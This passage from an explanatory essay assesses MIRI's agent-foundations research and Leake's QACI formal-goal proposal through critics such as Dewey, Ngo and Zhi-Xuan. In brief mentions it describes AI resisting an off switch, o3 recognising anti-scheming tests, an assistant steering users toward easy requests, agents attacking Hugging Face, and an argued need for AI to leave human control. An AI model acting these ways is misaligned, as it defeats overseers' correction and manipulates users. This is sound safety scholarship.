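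QACI relies on the same kind of limit. Its signature protects the user's answer only if the AI can't compute the signature itself, so a stronger AI makes that part of the problem harder. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, John Maxwell made the related point that hostile hypotheses in the universal prior appear only in the unbounded version of prediction and may be a quirk of that one algorithm. Wentworth agreed that one algorithm's failure doesn't make a problem hard, because researchers can choose another.

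Even where the implication holds, it says little about what to do first. Suppose someone has a program, p, that acts acceptably in every situation. They can turn it into a formal goal:

U(a) = 1 if p would take action a, and 0 otherwise

An ideal optimiser with this goal does exactly what p would do, so any acceptable program that makes no random choices provides a goal that passes Leake's first step. But nobody can write this goal without already having p. So if a practical solution exists, an unbounded one does too, but that alone is no reason to look for the unbounded one first. The reason has to be Hobson's claim that the unbounded solution is easier to find, or Yudkowsky's claim that it clears up confusion.

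The historical evidence for those claims is mixed. Soares cites Turing's theory of computation, Shannon's chess paper and Kolmogorov's foundations for probability, all of which were useful to later engineers. Yet insurers had been calculating with probabilities for more than 150 years before Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933. Soares also said that, more recently, Judea Pearl and others had replaced a whole class of programmers' special rules for handling uncertainty with a general theory of probabilistic networks. Jacob Cannell, a critic who commented on MIRI's essay, replied that the theory had replaced such rules in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks later replaced them almost everywhere else. Neither of them counted the theories that never proved useful.

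People also disagree about which problem is simpler. MIRI chose diamond because it seemed far easier to specify than human values. A researcher at Orthogonal considers it harder than alignment, since a definition of diamond has to stay valid through every change in physics, whereas QACI only has to locate a file and a person. Cannell thought that anyone who could transfer enough of a human world model to define diamond might as well give the machine a better goal.

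### Limits on computation as part of the theory

A more basic objection is that good reasoning may consist largely of dealing with limits. Stuart Russell's work on bounded optimality, such as the letter-sorting example, shows that the most accurate method may not belong in the best program for a given machine. Someone who starts with perfect accuracy and then cuts it back could therefore miss the best program. Kosoy's theory also assumes from the beginning that an agent can't represent the world exactly, although some of its algorithms are still too slow to run.

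A reader of MIRI's essay applied the objection to the diamond problem. The worry that a true model of the world might contain no carbon atoms makes sense for a machine with a single complete model, but a real machine would keep several, some coarse and some detailed, and use the detailed ones only when the precision was worth the extra computation. The problem then is to keep the models linked, so that the right arrangement of particles in one still counts as carbon in another. The reader expected AI developers to solve this anyway, because a machine that couldn't link its models would not be very capable.

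Eli Sennesh, another commenter, wanted safety theorems that mention an agent's resources directly. For instance, one might prove that as an agent's memory and speed grow, it becomes less certain of its values and acts more cautiously until it gets further training, with a known bound on how fast this happens. A theory of the unlimited optimiser describes only the end of this growth, while such a theorem would help with the most dangerous period in Leake's plan, when the agent can already act but doesn't yet understand its goal.

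Yudkowsky accepts that starting from the unbounded case can remove the difficulty it is meant to study. For example, someone might explain how an agent trusts its successor by assuming the agent simulates the successor exactly, but this explanation doesn't cover successors more capable than the agent. He suggests being suspicious when a paper is too easy to write, and making whatever it left out a new requirement.

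Defenders of MIRI's approach also doubt that a limited AI would work well if the ideal it approximates is bad. A reviewer had objected that real agents will use heuristics, or rules of thumb, and won't reason by proving theorems. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. This is plausible for reasoning about oneself, where the trouble isn't specific to logic, but it can be wrong for goals. In the earlier example of an AI that pursues wealth and ignores free time, the weak optimiser left people better off and the unlimited one did the most harm.

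### Whether rationality has a simple ideal form

The unbounded approach is more attractive to someone who expects a neat theory of ideal reasoning to exist. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named this expectation "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. Ngo contrasted momentum, which physicists can define with a short equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness, which biologists can't treat this way because it depends on an organism's whole body, genes and surroundings. Someone who thinks intelligence resembles momentum will look for its equation, while someone who thinks it resembles fitness will expect a long list of special cases.

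Ngo was sceptical because human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks. This messiness could be a serious problem for Leake's plan, because different kinds of ideal reflection could give different answers if a person's values contain contradictions that no further thought would resolve. The choice between them would then be partly arbitrary.

The comparison is not conclusive, and Ngo admitted that he was explaining his position more than justifying it. One defender of MIRI's style of research answered that giving up this kind of realism would hardly change their opinion of the work. A commenter pointed out that astronomers who believed planets move in circles were wrong about the shape but right to expect a mathematical rule. Ngo now holds a view very close to the one he criticised.

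### Relevance to the systems people build

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes MIRI's research on agent design as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. The most detailed sceptical assessment is Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Dewey led research on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant.

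Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories are unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people should worry about any advanced AI whose workings they can't describe. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide such a description. He put the chance that it would apply to early advanced AI at about 25 per cent. If the research matured and researchers did little other work on alignment, he gave it about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. Allowing for other work, he lowered this to about 10 per cent.

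His main reason was that he could find no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. One can describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's method, but that description may be too far from how the network works to help explain its failures. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker kind of usefulness.

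Since 2017 developers have built their most capable systems by training large neural networks, which supports Dewey's doubt. But the doubt applies mainly to theories meant as blueprints, and unbounded analysis can also help people notice a problem. In an email that Soares reproduces, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI's off switch. People first joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Later they realise that nobody knows how to design an AI that neither resists the switch nor tries to get it pressed. Stuart Armstrong's first solution failed completely, but Yudkowsky counted it as progress because it gave others something definite to repair. Yudkowsky expected practical solutions to come much later and to have very simple ideas at their core.

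Dewey also counted the lack of interest among AI researchers as evidence against the approach. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own advisers had reviewed some of MIRI's papers. After these reviews, Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that this research had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other technical work, although some of its advisers thought that versions of it could be valuable. The reviews do little to settle the disagreement, because Soares had expected something like them. Before the reviews of one paper, he gave a 20 per cent chance that Open Philanthropy's advisers would rate its importance for AI risk as good, and he still thought the work worth doing.

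Soares agreed with a reviewer that people probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. He said he and the reviewer disagreed about how hard it is to align a very capable AI without understanding its reasoning, and about how easily basic research can change which kind of AI comes first. Someone who is pessimistic about aligning AI through training may want to pursue MIRI's theories even at a 10 per cent chance of success, while someone who is optimistic has little need for them.

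Dewey was fairly optimistic about one such alternative, training an AI directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then need a series of steps that people endorsed. The training that Schoen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 is a partial test of this idea, but the model often recognised the tests, so its improvement gives much less confidence than Dewey hoped for.

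### Whether an AI should maximise anything

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions the ideal of an optimiser that ranks every option by a single score, because people often have no such ranking. Suppose a town can't say whether it prefers a wood or a library, and adding £100 to the library's budget doesn't settle the question. No score can represent this, because if the wood and the library had the same score, the extra £100 would make the library better than the wood.

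The usual reply is that anyone without a complete ranking can be exploited. A trader could persuade the town to swap the library with the extra £100 for the wood, and then the wood for the library without it, leaving the town £100 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an agent can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up, so the town would refuse the second swap. If that is right, a rational agent need not be an optimiser.

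They also point out that exact maximisation is computationally intractable for many scores, and that almost any behaviour maximises some score. For example, an AI that does nothing is optimal if doing nothing scores highest. Knowing that an AI will maximise expected value is therefore little help in predicting what it will do unless one also knows something about the score.

As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest AI tools that work on one task at a time and don't compare outcomes across tasks. Suppose an assistant expects to score 0.9 on an easy request and 0.6 on a hard one. If it adds up its scores over ten requests, it gets 9 points from a user who asks only easy questions and 6 from one who asks only hard ones, so it has a reason to steer users towards easy questions. An assistant that only compares answers to the same series of requests has no such reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues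 acknowledge that nobody knows how to build such tools reliably on a large scale. They also wrote that most existing AI systems were best thought of as tools, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 hardly fit that description.

The objection is stronger against maximisation as a general standard of rationality than against QACI. In QACI, the hypothetical user can give a low score to any action that would settle open questions on other people's behalf, and a high score to one that creates only limited tools. Leake also doesn't require the real agent to maximise exactly. But QACI still needs a number for every action, so the user must turn incomplete preferences into a complete ranking. A powerful optimiser would then act on differences in score that the user may never have meant.

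### Leake's claim that there is no other way

Leake claims that only a formal goal can give lasting confidence in an AI beyond human control. This claim is strongest against methods that rely on people checking the AI's work, since people may be unable to judge a system far more capable than they are. If they can't, confidence has to rest on what each version of the AI passes on to the next, and a mathematical goal is easy to copy exactly.

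An AI could pass on something other than a complete goal. Nayebi's agent, described earlier, builds successors that are also willing to accept correction, at least in a mathematical model. To show that there is no other way, Leake would have to rule out this approach and others that nobody has invented yet. A more reasonable claim is that a formal goal is one of the few candidates.

The claim matters only if the AI has to leave human control. Leake thinks it does, because only an enormously capable AI could save the world from the other AIs that people will build. Leake doubts that governments can delay those AIs by more than a few years, and worries that warnings about powerful AI will tempt some governments to join the race to build it.

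Roman Leventov disagreed with both claims. He pointed to the view that people don't need such an AI for an excellent future, and thought a combination of existing safety methods might work if companies had the right incentives. He would consider it reckless to release the AI while computer networks were insecure and institutions weren't ready for it, even if everyone believed its design was sound, because everyone might be wrong.

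Another commenter suggested building an AI with adjustable capability and raising it only as far as necessary. A moderately capable AI might use biotechnology or better computer security to end the immediate danger, then leave the remaining problems to people. The commenter thought this much easier than having an AI solve the hardest problems in alignment and launch a successor, but had seen no plan for building such an AI that didn't look doomed.

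Some researchers who share Leake's interest in the theory of agents also reject the end goal. *My research agenda in agent foundations* sees no path to success in which a single AI works out human values and maximises them throughout the universe. It also argues that the next person to join the field would probably do more good by helping to slow AI down.

### The research today

MIRI no longer gives this work priority. According to its 2024 strategy update, it concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, moved to a more engineering-heavy approach between 2017 and 2020, and now puts policy and communications first. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the latest change came because its leaders had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. They did not say the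 method was mistaken.

Because of the change, the field lost its best-known institution. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported that MIRI had closed its agent foundations team and that he had been out of work for over a month. In a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, someone helping to set up AFFINE, a replacement network for several former members, wrote that it had received only a little funding and that the field still had no new home.

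MIRI (2025) said in its December 2025 appeal for donations that it was working out how to stop the development of superintelligence, and that it was still supporting "a small amount" of its own technical alignment research. One employee, commenting on the appeal in a personal capacity, thought the old team had been a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. MIRI's 2026 posts include a memo on China's attitude to AI governance and the launch of a news channel about AI.

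Elsewhere the work continues in small groups and scattered papers, including the recent ones by Demski, Kosoy, Wyeth and Hutter discussed earlier. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* quotes Dovetail's mission, which is to use mathematics to understand the nature of AI agents before powerful ones arrive. Few of these researchers are trying to complete Leake's two steps. In 2023 Leake expected Orthogonal to make significant progress within months or years, but no version of QACI more developed than that year's is known.

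Those still working on this disagree about how to tell whether they are succeeding. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) argued that the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He found it hard to see how experiments would bear on his work, and compared the suggestion that he run some to asking why he hadn't soldered together a prototype. A critic replied that experiments are how researchers find out whether their mathematics describes anything real. Another commenter defended Altair by citing Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without running experiments, though he had a good deal of experience with computing.
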